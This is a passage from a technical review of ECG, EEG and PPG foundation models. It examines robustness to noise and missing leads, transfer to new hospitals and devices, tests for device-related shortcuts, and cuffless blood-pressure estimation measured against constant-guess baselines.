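TolerantECG has the best score in every row, but it already has much of this advantage on clean ECGs. It beats BYOL by 0.020 on clean recordings and by 0.027 on those with both kinds of damage, so only 0.007 of the 0.027 margin reflects greater tolerance. ECG-FM's score falls less than TolerantECG's between the first row and the last. The losses from noise alone are small partly because the test left each lead free of added noise about half the time.

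Training on damaged copies helped. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the parts of the method separately, the part that used damaged copies did better than the part that used text, and the combination did best in all four conditions. Accuracy on clean ECGs did not fall. But all the competitors were pretrained, and none was a network trained from scratch on the same damaged ECGs, so the benefit of pretraining itself remains unknown.

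Morel and colleagues compared training on noisy ECGs with denoising for ordinary supervised networks. On 44 PTB-XL diagnoses, a classifier trained on clean ECGs had an AUROC of 0.925 on clean recordings and 0.879 under the −1.5 dB mixture. An equivalent classifier trained on noisy ECGs scored 0.923 under the same noise, recovering almost all of the loss. Running a denoising network before the clean-trained classifier raised its score under noise to 0.909.

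The noise-trained classifier had an advantage because it was trained and tested on the same noise mixture, and the comparison does not include its score on clean ECGs. Its result is still a strong baseline for any foundation model tested on familiar noise, since simple augmentation may be enough to handle such noise.

AUROC can also hide changes that would matter in a clinic. Noise raised one clean-trained classifier's sensitivity from 0.815 to 0.852 but cut its specificity from 0.863 to 0.697, so the classifier flagged many more healthy recordings as abnormal.

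### Learning from real artefacts

Designers can train on the artefacts already present in their data instead of adding synthetic noise. *SiamQuality* does this for PPG, with 36 million pairs of 30-second segments from about 21,000 intensive-care patients. An automatic quality check pairs a segment without artefacts with another, recorded within five minutes of it, in which artefacts cover more than a fifth of the signal. The encoder learns to give the two segments similar vectors, starting with pairs that differ little in quality and moving on to pairs that differ more.

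The domain prior is the assumption that a patient's physiological state changes little in five minutes, so most of the difference within a pair should be artefact. But if the quality check mislabels irregular beats as artefacts, the encoder would learn to ignore those beats.

The closest control used the same network and five-minute window but chose the partner segment without regard to quality. Compared with this control, pairing by quality and gradually increasing the difficulty reduced the error in systolic blood pressure from 10.94 to 10.32 mmHg and in breathing rate from 2.08 to 1.84 breaths per minute. For atrial fibrillation, the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.63 to 0.68. The gains are small, and the paper does not report the spread between training runs, but results improved on all six test datasets.

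Enlarging the network from 50 layers to 152 improved the blood pressure and breathing rate estimates more than the quality pairing did, cutting their errors to 8.60 mmHg and 0.89 breaths per minute. The atrial fibrillation score rose only to 0.71. The quality pairing therefore accounts for some of the final model's results, but less than network size does for blood pressure and breathing rate.

The test recordings came from other datasets and contained real artefacts, so their noise was not designed to match the training noise. Artefacts still affected the encoder's performance considerably. Over half of the atrial fibrillation recordings had artefacts in more than 90% of the signal, and excluding recordings with artefacts in over 80% of the signal raised the F1 score from 0.71 to as much as 0.90.

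The results also depended on fine-tuning. With the encoder frozen, the atrial fibrillation score fell to 0.61 and the breathing error more than doubled. SiamQuality had mixed results against earlier supervised models. On heart rate, it beat the Deep PPG network on two datasets and lost on a third. Those models differed from SiamQuality in design and training, so the comparisons do not show how well the same network would have done without pretraining.

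In a further test on premature ventricular beats, SiamQuality reached an F1 score of only 0.52, whereas the study that supplied the data had reported over 0.95. The SiamQuality paper attributes the low score to the small, unbalanced dataset. The pairing rule may also have contributed, because an extra beat can appear in one segment but not in the paired segment a few minutes later.

### Noise absent from training

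A stricter test uses disturbances that no model in the comparison was deliberately trained on. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on *TRACE*, a supervised ECG network with a domain prior in its architecture. They trained it from scratch on about 16,000 PTB-XL recordings, so it is not a foundation model. TRACE compresses each ECG into 32 numbers, divided into groups for blood supply, heart structure and electrical conduction. To diagnose a disease, it can use only the group its designers assigned to that disease, such as the conduction group for a conduction disorder.

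The noise test added Gaussian noise with a fifth of each lead's standard deviation, or about 14 dB. The drift test added a 0.2 Hz wave at about 3 dB, after the filter that would normally have removed it. The scores below are F1 scores on PTB-XL, in per cent, averaged over five diagnostic classes. ECGFounder, whose encoder guided AnyPPG, and HeartLang, another pretrained ECG model, were both evaluated with linear probing.

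| Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | Drift | Two leads missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 72.6 | 72.1 | 52.1 | 67.3 |
| Plain convolutional network (ResNet1D) | 72.2 | 71.8 | 30.4 | 63.1 |
| ECGFounder | 71.2 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| HeartLang | 68.8 | 67.6 | 21.8 | 55.2 |

Jia and colleagues attribute TRACE's resistance to how they built it. The Gaussian test gives little support for this, because the plain network lost no more than TRACE. The models differed much more under drift, where TRACE lost 20 points, the plain network lost twice as many, and ECGFounder lost fewer than 5.

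ECGFounder's advantage under drift may come from its pretraining on more than ten million labelled ECGs. Model size does not explain it, since HeartLang is larger and lost 47 points. HeartLang was pretrained on far fewer recordings, about 800,000, and with a different method, so this comparison cannot show whether the amount of data, the labels or the training method made the difference.

Another experiment suggests that clinical knowledge contributed little to TRACE's accuracy on clean ECGs. When the team assigned the diagnoses to arbitrary groups of numbers and retrained the network, AUROC changed by at most 0.34 percentage points and the F1 score stayed level. AUROC fell by 1.7 points when the team removed both the grouping and a penalty that keeps the groups distinct. Separate groups therefore seem to help even when they don't follow cardiology. The team did not repeat the noise tests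 on these variants, so its claim that the architecture is robust lacks the most relevant control.

In their EEG benchmark, Širca and colleagues compared six pretrained foundation models with EEGNet, a supervised network with only 3,400 parameters, under the same rules. They fine-tuned the foundation models on clean recordings from ten datasets, trained EEGNet from scratch, and then damaged the test recordings. They dropped one foundation model, BIOT, from the comparison because it failed to learn most of the tasks.

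The table covers the eight datasets with enough channels for every test. The clean scores are balanced accuracy (the mean accuracy over classes) in per cent, and the other columns show how far it fell, in percentage points. For the last two columns, each channel had a 50% chance of being lost.

| Model | Clean | White noise, −5 dB | Channels set to zero | Channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroRVQ | 70.7 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 4.8 |
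| REVE | 69.3 | 20.1 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| CBraMod | 67.0 | 18.1 | 10.8 | – |
| BrainOmni | 66.7 | 6.3 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| EEGNet | 65.9 | 11.9 | 8.4 | – |
| LaBraM | 65.1 | 12.4 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

NeuroRVQ and REVE had the best scores on clean data but fell below EEGNet, a small network, under white noise. Only BrainOmni clearly beat EEGNet under that noise. EEGNet's average loss is slightly understated because its score on the seizure dataset rose by 9.6 points when noise was added, probably by chance. Without that dataset, its average loss would be 15.0 points, still less than the losses of NeuroRVQ, REVE and CBraMod.

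BrainOmni compresses all the channels into 16 variables before its main network processes them, and its pretraining included both magnetic and electrical recordings of the brain. Širca and colleagues consider both as possible reasons for its robustness, but could not separate their effects. The noise may favour compression because they generated it independently for each channel, and averaging n such channels reduces its standard deviation by a factor of √n.

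The sleep datasets fit this explanation. They have only two and four channels, so there is little to average, and BrainOmni lost 41 and 51 points on them, compared with 42 and 41 for EEGNet. Real noise often spreads across neighbouring electrodes, so BrainOmni's advantage might be smaller in practice. The benchmark also has no noise results for the same architectures trained from scratch, so it cannot show how much of any encoder's robustness comes from pretraining.

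### Missing leads and channels

Knowledge of how leads relate should be most useful when some are missing. Any two limb leads of the ECG determine the other four, so a model can in principle reconstruct a missing limb lead exactly, but not a missing chest lead.

Some missing-lead tests are easier than they look because the limb leads are redundant. The test in the TRACE paper set two randomly chosen leads to zero in each recording. Of the 66 possible pairs, 15 consist of two limb leads, and the remaining leads then still contain all the information. A faulty right-arm electrode would do more damage. TRACE lost 5.3 points in this test and the plain network lost 9.1, but ECGFounder lost only 4.0. TRACE's penalty for mixing information between groups and its separation of the diagnoses may have helped, though a supervised transformer with neither feature also lost only 4.1 points.

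In a harder version of the test, each lead had a 50% chance of being set to zero. AUROC fell by 0.012 for TolerantECG, 0.004 for ECG-FM and 0.036 for MERL. TolerantECG and ECG-FM were pretrained with missing leads, but MERL was not. All three were fine-tuned with missing leads, so pretraining with them may bring a further benefit, although the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. TolerantECG also had the highest AUROC at every number of available leads, with the clearest advantage at four or fewer. Portable devices often record that few, but they also differ from hospital machines in other ways.

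Robustness also depends on the type of diagnosis. With both noise and missing leads, TolerantECG's AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.953 for rhythm labels and from 0.884 to 0.841 for labels describing the shape of the waveform. A single good lead may be enough to show an irregular rhythm, but many abnormalities of shape appear only in particular leads.

Some of the harm attributed to missing channels comes from how researchers represent them. In the EEG benchmark, BrainOmni lost 12.8 points with missing channels filled with zeros, but only 2.4 with the same channels left out of the input. The other three encoders that accept a variable number of channels also did better when channels were left out. These encoders evidently treat a flat line as an unfamiliar signal. It is unknown whether ECG encoders do the same, and those with twelve fixed inputs cannot simply leave a lead out.

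REVE was the most robust when missing channels were replaced with zeros, perhaps because its pretraining dropped 10% of the channels. But LaBraM came within a point of REVE, and EEGNet, which had no pretraining, came within two. The benchmark also used only one random selection of missing channels for all recordings in a dataset, so differences this small could depend on which channels were selected.

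## Performance on new devices, hospitals and populations

Moving a model to another hospital changes many properties of the data at once, including the machine, its filters, the mix of patients and the way doctors label diagnoses, whereas adding noise or removing leads changes one at a time. Researchers call any such difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on a distribution shift.

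Most tests of ECG foundation models on a new source reduce the shift by training a new head on the pretrained encoder, or fine-tuning the whole network, with labelled recordings from that source. A few apply a finished classifier unchanged, as a clinic without labelled data would have to. The two kinds of test give very different results.

### With labelled data from the new source

*Benchmarking ECG FMs* compared eight foundation models on 26 tasks from 12 public datasets. Its main baseline, S4, was a small network trained from scratch on each task. After fine-tuning, three models often beat S4 at interpreting adult ECGs: ECGFounder, ECG-CPC (which uses contrastive predictive coding) and ECG-JEPA (which learns to predict an encoder's representation of hidden parts of an ECG). Four others, including MERL and HuBERT-ECG, generally did not. Although ECG-JEPA's pretraining data contained no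 paediatric recordings, it reached an AUROC of 0.911 on children's ECGs, against 0.897 for S4.

Pretraining also reduced the number of labels needed. When predicting heart ultrasound findings from ECGs, ECG-JEPA used only 11 to 42% as many labelled ECGs to match the accuracy that S4 reached with 250 to 1,000. But each task in the benchmark drew its training and test recordings from the same dataset, so the results measure how well an encoder adapts to a new source. They don't show how well a finished classifier would perform at a different hospital.

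The gain over S4 tends to shrink as the amount of labelled data grows. The table gives AUROCs from *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (2026) for two frozen encoders and S4, with the datasets ordered by size.

| Dataset | ECGs | ECGFounder, frozen | ECG-JEPA, frozen | S4, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC-Extra | 3,441 | 0.907 | 0.902 | 0.852 |
| CPSC2018 | 6,867 | 0.966 | 0.975 | 0.962 |
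| Georgia | 10,286 | 0.924 | 0.910 | 0.903 |
| Chapman | 10,646 | 0.967 | 0.964 | 0.963 |
| SPH | 25,770 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Ningbo | 34,808 | 0.961 | 0.971 | 0.972 |

ECGFounder scored 0.055 higher than S4 on the smallest dataset and lower than S4 on the two largest. ECGFounder's pretraining included none of these datasets, whereas ECG-JEPA's included unlabelled recordings from Chapman and Ningbo. The datasets also differ in their labels and patients, so size may not explain the whole pattern.

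Training a new head on an encoder can make the encoder look better than it is. *MS-ECG-FM* trains an encoder on ECGs paired with several kinds of clinical report, and tests it by linear probing on 98 labels from other hospital systems. The encoder's mean AUROC was 0.936, compared with 0.915 for ECGFounder. Even an encoder with random weights reached 0.836. On a dataset of structural heart disease, ECGFounder barely improved on random weights (0.792 against 0.761). MS-ECG-FM scored 0.834, probably because its training reports included ultrasound findings as well as ECG readings.

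Rankings and raw scores both need careful interpretation. ECG-CPC, MS-ECG-FM and xECG, the last from *BenchECG and xECG* (2025), each had the best overall results in the paper that introduced it. Scores from different hospitals may also reflect different tasks. In *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a classifier using frozen ECGFounder vectors detected conduction disorders with an F1 score of 0.95 on a Brazilian dataset and 0.87 on the German PTB-XL dataset. The Brazilian label covers three kinds of disorder and the German label covers ten, so the gap may have little to do with the change of continent.

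Pulse-wave (PPG) models have a weaker record than ECG models. SIGMA-PPG, for example, is weak on wrist recordings. *Unlocking the Specialization Capability of PPG Foundation Models for Wearable Signals* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPG foundation models did not consistently beat general-purpose time-series models, even after full fine-tuning.

### Mixing hospitals in pretraining

Pretraining an encoder on data from several hospitals is an obvious way to prepare it for new ones. Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, using 5.2 million ECGs from two American hospital systems, a Brazilian network and a hospital in Shanghai. They pretrained the same contrastive network on each collection separately and on all four together, treating two ECGs from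 the same patient as a positive pair. They then froze the encoder and trained heads to predict age and sex, the only labels available in all four collections.

When the head was trained and tested on the same dataset, pretraining on a mix of collections worked best. The average error in predicted age was 7.9 years, compared with 8.2 to 8.4 for encoders pretrained on a single collection. Among the single-collection encoders, the two pretrained on data from American hospitals predicted sex better than the two pretrained on data from the healthier Brazilian and Chinese populations. Khattak and colleagues suggest that sicker patients provide more varied signals. The American patients also had more ECGs each, which gives the contrastive loss more varied pairs, so health may not be the only cause.

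The result changed when the head was trained on data from one American hospital and used unchanged elsewhere. With the mixed encoder, the error in predicted age rose to about 24 years on the Brazilian ECGs and 14 on the Chinese ones. Half of the Brazilian patients fell within a 25-year age range, so guessing the average age for everyone would probably have done better than the model. The AUROC for sex fell to 0.60 and 0.66, respectively. Yet the same head worked well on British and German recordings, which the encoder had not been trained on.

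The failures occurred in collections that had been part of pretraining, and the contrastive loss may explain them. Two ECGs from one patient usually come from the same hospital, while most of the other ECGs in a mixed batch come from elsewhere. The encoder can therefore tell many unrelated recordings apart by traces of the device, without using information about the heart. A two-dimensional map of the encoder's vectors supports this explanation. Recordings clustered largely by collection, and the Brazilian ones formed two groups that matched the two types of recorder in use.

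Khattak and colleagues then built every batch from a single collection, so that identifying the hospital no longer helped the encoder. The errors in predicted age fell to about 8 years in Brazil and 7 in Shanghai, and the AUROC for sex rose to at least 0.93 in both. Accuracy at the American hospital barely changed. The encoder, data and loss were otherwise the same, which is strong evidence that the way the batches were built caused the failure. But part of the shortcut would remain if a hospital used several devices, and nobody has shown that the repair works equally well for diagnoses.

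### From twelve leads to one

Handheld recorders, watches and patches usually capture one or two leads, and few public recordings from them are labelled for anything but rhythm. Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, asked whether models trained on hospital ECGs could interpret such recordings without retraining. They fine-tuned their own model, RELAY, and seven published foundation models on 12-lead ECGs, then tested them on real device recordings.

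On a handheld recorder that approximates lead I, the published models had AUROCs from 0.41 to 0.81 for normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation, and RELAY reached 0.88. On an adhesive patch, with five rhythm and beat labels, the published models averaged 0.48 to 0.70 and RELAY averaged 0.82. The patch matches no standard lead, so users of most of these models must label its signal as one of the standard leads. ST-MEM, a transformer pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of an ECG, scored from 0.50 to 0.82 depending on which lead was chosen.

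Alarm thresholds transferred even less well. Coppola and colleagues chose thresholds that gave 90% specificity on 12-lead ECGs, then applied them to the devices. Four published models flagged almost every recording as atrial fibrillation, and three found at most 11% of the cases on the handheld recorder. RELAY did better, but its specificity on that recorder was only 41%, so it would raise a false alarm for more than half of the patients without atrial fibrillation.

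Device recordings differ from hospital recordings in noise, electrode placement and number of leads. To isolate the effect of the number of leads, Coppola and colleagues removed leads from hospital ECGs in 29 benchmarks, 24 of them classification tasks. The table shows the average drop in AUROC on the classification tasks.

| Leads available | Seven published models | RELAY |
|---|---|---|
| Lead I | 0.145 to 0.349 | 0.121 |
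| Lead II | 0.136 to 0.320 | 0.103 |
| Two random leads | 0.119 to 0.265 | 0.077 |
| One random lead | 0.199 to 0.324 | 0.130 |

RELAY had no initial advantage over the published models. With all twelve leads, its mean AUROC was 0.880, in the middle of their range of 0.860 to 0.897.

Much of the loss seems to come from the mismatch between training and use, rather than from missing information. ECGFounder lost 0.227 on lead I in this test, but only 0.053 in *MS-ECG-FM*, where a new linear head could learn from single-lead recordings. The two papers used different tasks, but the difference is too large to ignore. Coppola and colleagues also cite a 2021 challenge in which models developed for two leads scored within 2% of their 12-lead results.

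RELAY cuts each recorded lead into short segments and treats them as the nodes of a graph. It links all segments within a lead, and links segments from different leads if they were recorded at the same moment. A missing lead makes the graph smaller, whereas six of the seven published models need a flat line in its place. During pretraining, RELAY receives a random selection of one to twelve leads and learns to predict the type of each hidden segment.

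RELAY tested these choices separately. Replacing absent leads with zeros at the time of use, instead of leaving them out, lowered AUROC by 0.029 to 0.062. So at least one ECG encoder has the same problem with flat lines as the EEG encoders that Širca and colleagues tested. Pretraining without random selections of leads lowered AUROC by a further 0.018 to 0.039.

RELAY also leaves out some obvious physiological knowledge. Adding information about which lead each segment came from lowered its AUROC by 0.018 to 0.033, and adding the order of the segments lowered it by 0.020. Those tests covered only six rhythm and conduction diagnoses. Lead identity matters more for locating damage in the heart muscle, so the flexibility RELAY gains by omitting it may reduce accuracy on diagnoses that depend on this. Neither the tests nor the labels on the device recordings covered such diagnoses.

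### Good transfer for the wrong reason

Suppose a hospital uses one ECG machine for routine check-ups and another on the cardiac ward. A head can then score well by recognising the machine. It will also score well on new patients from that hospital, and at any other hospital where similar traces happen to come from similar patients. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* argues more generally that performance alone cannot show whether an encoder's vectors are unaffected by the source of the data.

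*PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-step test for such shortcuts in a frozen encoder with a linear head. The steps are recover, stress, intervene and verify.

The recover step measures how much an encoder's vectors reveal about recording conditions, such as the device, site or electrode reference. A simple classifier q tries to identify the condition uᵢ from the vector hᵢ, and its score is

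LPI = (1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ q(uᵢ | hᵢ) / q₀(uᵢ) ],

where N is the number of test recordings and q₀ is the frequency of each condition in the training data. The result is in bits. It is zero if the vectors are no help, and about 1.58 if they always identify one of three equally common sites.

A high score does not mean that a diagnostic head uses this information, and it does not predict how well the head will transfer. Mussabayeva and colleagues trained heads on data from one of three groups of PTB-XL sites and tested them on data from the other two. ECGFounder and MERL revealed the most about the site (0.28 and 0.34 bits) and had cross-site AUROCs of 0.859 and 0.874. An encoder trained by masked reconstruction revealed almost nothing (0.007 bits) but had an AUROC of only 0.706. In a set of EEG experiments, however, the encoders that revealed the most transferred worst. The best ECG encoders in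 the comparison were not foundation models; one, a network trained on PTB-XL for the diagnostic task alone, reached 0.894.

The stress step looks at the head's decisions. Mussabayeva and colleagues train two heads on the same vectors. For the exposed head, device and diagnosis are linked in the training data. For the control head, they reweight the data so that the two are independent. They then fix both heads and change only how much each test recording counts:

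weight(y, u) ∝ π(y, u) / p(y, u).

Here y is the diagnosis, u is the device, p is how often each combination of the two occurs in the test data, and π is how often it should occur in the scenario under study. In the aligned scenario, the original link between device and diagnosis holds. In the reversed one, the device that used to supply mostly normal ECGs supplies mostly abnormal ones. Both scenarios use the same signals and have the same total shares of each device and each diagnosis.

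A head that relies on the device will do worse when the link is reversed. The excess vulnerability, G, is the extra AUROC that the exposed head loses compared with the control head:

G = [A_aligned(exposed) − A_reversed(exposed)] − [A_aligned(control) − A_reversed(control)],

where A is the AUROC. If G is below 0.01 in the ECG tests, or statistically indistinguishable from zero, the verdict is that the head does not rely on the device, and the test stops.

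Otherwise, the intervene step tries to remove the shortcut without retraining the heads. It uses training data to find the directions in which the vectors vary with recording conditions, and deletes them:

T(h) = h − W⁺ U Uᵀ W (h − μ).

W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, U holds the directions to delete, μ is the mean vector, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For ECGs, the method first subtracts the average vector for each diagnosis, since otherwise the difference between two devices would partly be a difference between sick and healthy patients.

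In the verify step, the repair must reduce G by more than deleting any of a set of random directions does, and it must leave ordinary accuracy nearly intact. For ECGs, this means the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in AUROC may not fall below −0.01.

### Planted and natural shortcuts

Mussabayeva and colleagues first planted a shortcut in EEG recordings. EEG voltages are measured against a reference, and software can recompute a recording with a different reference without changing the underlying brain activity. They made three versions of each recording, each with a different reference, and trained the exposed head on data in which one reference was associated with abnormal EEGs. The encoders were small networks trained for the study, not foundation models.

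With encoders trained for both diagnosis and reconstruction, the exposed head's AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.611 when the link between reference and disease was reversed, while the control head's stayed at 0.774. For one normal recording, the exposed head of one encoder put the probability of an abnormality at 76% with the reference linked to disease, but at 14% and 19% with the other two references. After the repair, all three versions of the recording were classified as normal.

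The ECG tests used 8,888 PTB-XL recordings from two devices at one site. On one device 82% of the ECGs were normal, and on the other only 29%, so here the link between device and label was already in the data. The models tested were ECGFounder and CLEF-Small, a single-lead foundation model. The second-to-last column of the table shows how much the repair lowers ordinary AUROC.

| Encoder and link | G before repair | G after repair | Change in AUROC | Verdict |
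|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, diagnosis only, planted link | 0.197 | −0.001 | 0.000 | Repair accepted |
| EEG, diagnosis and reconstruction, planted link | 0.225 | 0.001 | +0.001 | Repair accepted |
| ECGFounder, strong natural link | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Repair accepted |
| ECGFounder, weak natural link | 0.00007 | – | – | No reliance found |
| CLEF-Small, strong natural link | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | Repair refused |

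The EEG rows show why transfer tests can miss a shortcut. Deleting the directions that the exposed head relied on barely changed the ordinary scores, including those of heads trained with one reference and tested with another, so good scores on these tests did not rule out the shortcut.

The repair removed 91% of ECGFounder's excess vulnerability. In CLEF-Small, the direction that the repair deleted also carried information about the diagnosis, so diagnostic performance fell by almost four times the permitted limit. Someone who had erased every trace of the device would have damaged the model without noticing. CLEF-Small contained less information about the device than ECGFounder did, but its head relied on that information more.

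The link between device and normal ECG was weak for a different pair of devices, which had almost the same odds of a normal ECG. ECGFounder's near-zero result on that pair suggests that reweighting does not create a vulnerability by itself.

The ECG results do not show that the heads recognised hardware, because the two devices were used in different years and for different kinds of patient. A head given only age, sex and year of recording, with no ECG, had a G of 0.061, which is higher than ECGFounder's and about the same as CLEF-Small's. When Mussabayeva and colleagues restricted the data to the 1990s, when both devices were in use, ECGFounder's G fell to 0.014, only 0.004 above that of the head without an ECG. CLEF-Small's was 0.050, which is 0.040 above it. CLEF-Small's shortcut therefore goes well beyond what age, sex and year can explain, whereas ECGFounder's may come mostly from patient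 mix and recording era.

The distinction may matter less to a hospital than it seems. A head that relies on which patients used to be recorded on which machine will fail when the hospital changes its workflow, even if it does not identify the machine. But the reversal in these tests was artificial. An accepted repair also covers only the link that was tested, so a different change of practice could expose another shortcut.

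### Which shifts pretraining covers

The evidence for pretraining is strongest when a new hospital records standard 12-lead ECGs and can label some of them. A pretrained model may then need only a few hundred labelled ECGs to match a model trained without pretraining on a thousand or more. The advantage is less certain when labels are plentiful, and so far it is inconsistent for PPG models on wearable data.

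Pretraining on hospital ECGs is not enough by itself to prepare a classifier for a device with fewer leads. Performance on such a device depends heavily on how the model represents missing leads, and even RELAY would need new thresholds before use. Pretraining on data from several hospitals can make transfer worse if the training objective rewards the encoder for recognising where a recording came from.

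A change in the link between recording conditions and disease is the shift that pretraining hides most easily. During local fine-tuning, a head learns whatever link exists in the local data, and using that link improves its score on a test set from the same hospital. An ordinary external test will reveal the problem only if the link differs at the new site. To show that a model relies on physiology, developers therefore need to break the link deliberately, as the stress step does.

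## Blood pressure estimated from pulse waves

A model that estimates blood pressure from a pulse wave can look accurate while using little information from the signal, because most people's pressures lie near the average and an estimate close to the average is seldom far wrong. This is a real risk with photoplethysmography (PPG), which does not measure pressure directly. Any estimate from PPG depends on an assumed or learned link between the pulse wave and pressure, and physics provides one such link.

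### Why the pulse speeds up

Each heartbeat sends a wave along the arteries, and the wave travels faster through stiff walls than through elastic ones. For an artery modelled as an elastic tube, the Moens–Korteweg equation gives the speed of the wave:

PWV = √( E h / (2 r ρ) ).

E is the stiffness of the wall, h its thickness, r the radius of the artery and ρ the density of blood. Arteries also stiffen as the pressure inside them rises, and a common approximation makes the relation exponential:

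E = E₀ · exp(ζP).

P is the pressure, E₀ is the stiffness at zero pressure, and ζ is a stiffness coefficient. The pulse travels a distance L in a transit time of L/PWV, so the transit time is proportional to exp(−ζP/2) if nothing else changes.

Take a coefficient of 0.017 per mmHg and a transit time of 200 ms. A rise of 10 mmHg multiplies the time by exp(−0.085), or about 0.92, which shortens it to 184 ms. Solving for pressure gives

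ΔP = −(2/ζ) · ln(T_new / T_old),

so near 200 ms, a timing error of 1 ms shifts the estimate by about 0.6 mmHg.

The equation estimates changes in pressure better than it estimates the level. If one person's pulse travels 10% further than another's and the two people are otherwise identical, the equation puts the first person's pressure 11 mmHg too low. Devices based on timing therefore usually need a cuff reading from the wearer to calibrate the level.

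Transit time is also awkward to measure because it requires sensors at two points on the arteries. Many devices instead measure the time from the R peak of the ECG to the pulse's arrival at the finger. Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* that this interval includes the delay before the aortic valve opens, which changes with stress and medication. If that delay shortened by 10 ms and a model attributed the whole change to a faster pulse wave, its estimate would rise by about 6 mmHg even if blood pressure had not changed.

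A single PPG sensor gives no transit time, so a model has to estimate blood pressure from the shape of the pulse. *Exploring the Limitations of Blood Pressure Estimation Using the Photoplethysmography Signal* (Dias, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) shows two recordings from one surgical patient. The pressure was 120/75 mmHg (systolic/diastolic) in the first and 150/90 in the second, yet the PPG waves look almost the same.

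Dias and colleagues then trained a network to compare a new signal with a calibration signal from the same patient. One version used PPG, and the other used the pressure wave from inside an artery, rescaled to remove the actual pressures. With arterial waves, the network met a widely used accuracy standard, which requires a mean error within 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of the errors within 8 mmHg. With PPG, it did better than repeating the calibration reading, but they concluded that PPG may not hold enough information for accurate estimates. So the shape of a pulse carries information about pressure, but some of it seems to be missing from PPG.

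### Physics in the loss

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *PITN*, built a physics-informed network, which adds a penalty to the training loss when predictions break an assumed physical relation. For each heartbeat, they calculate three features u: the height of the pulse, the inverse of the delay between the outgoing and reflected waves (a stand-in for wave speed), and the heart rate. The network f estimates pressure from the signal x and these features. For two successive beats, the penalty starts from

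hᵢ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) + ∇ᵤf(xᵢ, uᵢ) · (uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ) − f(xᵢ₊₁, uᵢ₊₁).

The first two terms extrapolate linearly from one beat to the next, and the third is the network's actual estimate for the next beat. Training minimises the mean of hᵢ² along with the ordinary prediction error. Computing this penalty doesn't require measured pressures, so it can use unlabelled beats.

This penalty is a much looser constraint than the Moens–Korteweg equation. The physical knowledge is in the choice of features and the assumption that pressure varies smoothly with them. The penalty contains no stiffness coefficient, and a network that predicted the same pressure for every beat would satisfy it perfectly. The penalty also does not require a faster pulse wave to mean a higher pressure, so the network must learn that relationship from labelled beats.

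PITN is not a foundation model. Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each person, mostly on bioimpedance, which tracks blood flow through the electrical properties of the tissue. They labelled about one beat for every 0.5 mmHg of the person's pressure range, or roughly 120 beats for a range of 60 mmHg. For six people wearing wrist sensors, PITN's root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 11.0/10.1 mmHg. The error was 12.8/11.1 for an earlier physics-informed network and 14.4/13.1 for TimesNet, a general time-series network. PITN also receives the three features as inputs, so those features, rather than the penalty, may explain its lead over TimesNet.

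PITN's low error on PPG from 30 people mostly reflects how little each person's systolic pressure varied. Its systolic RMSE was 3.5 mmHg, but its estimates had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pressures. At that correlation, the RMSE must be at least √(1 − 0.44²) ≈ 0.90 times the standard deviation of the true pressures, so the typical standard deviation was at most about 3.9 mmHg. Always guessing a person's own average would have given an RMSE no higher than that. This calculation treats the averages over 30 people as if they described one person.

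### Comparison with a constant guess

The same check works for the mean absolute error, the usual measure in this field. If pressures follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average error from always guessing the mean is

E|P − μ| = σ · 2∫₀^∞ z φ(z) dz = σ · √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ,

where φ is the standard normal density. An error of 8 mmHg is half that of a constant guess when the standard deviation is 20 mmHg, and no better than one when it is 10 mmHg.

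Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025) measured this baseline in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*. They trained five networks from scratch on PulseDB, a collection of ten-second recordings from surgical and intensive-care patients. For the surgical patients, guessing the median gave an error of 14.9/9.4 mmHg, close to the 15.1/9.6 mmHg that the 0.80σ rule predicts.

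For new patients from both groups, the main network's error was 13.9/8.5 mmHg, only about 15% lower than the 16.5/9.8 from guessing the median. When the same patients appeared in training and testing, the error fell to 9.4/6.0, because the network could learn what was typical of each person.

That effect helps explain some of the very low published errors. Potail and colleagues cite PPG2ABP, a network with a reported error of 5.7/3.5 mmHg. Its published code splits overlapping recordings at random, which puts the same patients in both sets. They also cite a benchmark that kept patients separate, in which most models were only modestly more accurate than guessing the training mean and some were no better.

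Moulaeifard and colleagues trained nine versions of one type of network on different parts of PulseDB, then applied them unchanged to four other datasets. The table compares the lowest error of any version with the error of one version trained on surgical patients. The constant guess's error is 0.80 times each dataset's standard deviation. All figures are in mmHg.

| Test dataset | Standard deviation | Constant guess | Lowest error of nine versions | One version, trained on surgical patients |
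|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 21.8/10.5 | 17.4/8.4 | 16.27/8.61 | 18.45/8.61 |
| UCI | –/10.5 | –/8.4 | 19.70/10.35 | 25.05/10.83 |
| PPGBP | 20.5/11.2 | 16.4/8.9 | 18.69/8.21 | 18.69/8.67 |
| BCG | 15.3/9.3 | 12.2/7.4 | 10.05/5.90 | 10.05/6.93 |

The paper's summary gives the external errors as 10.0 to 18.6 mmHg systolic and 5.9 to 10.3 diastolic, although the lowest systolic error in its full results for UCI is 19.7. These ranges roughly span the best results for each dataset, picked after testing. The table leaves out UCI's systolic spread because the printed value, 11.2 mmHg, is hard to believe given that a network trained on UCI itself had an average error of 16.6.

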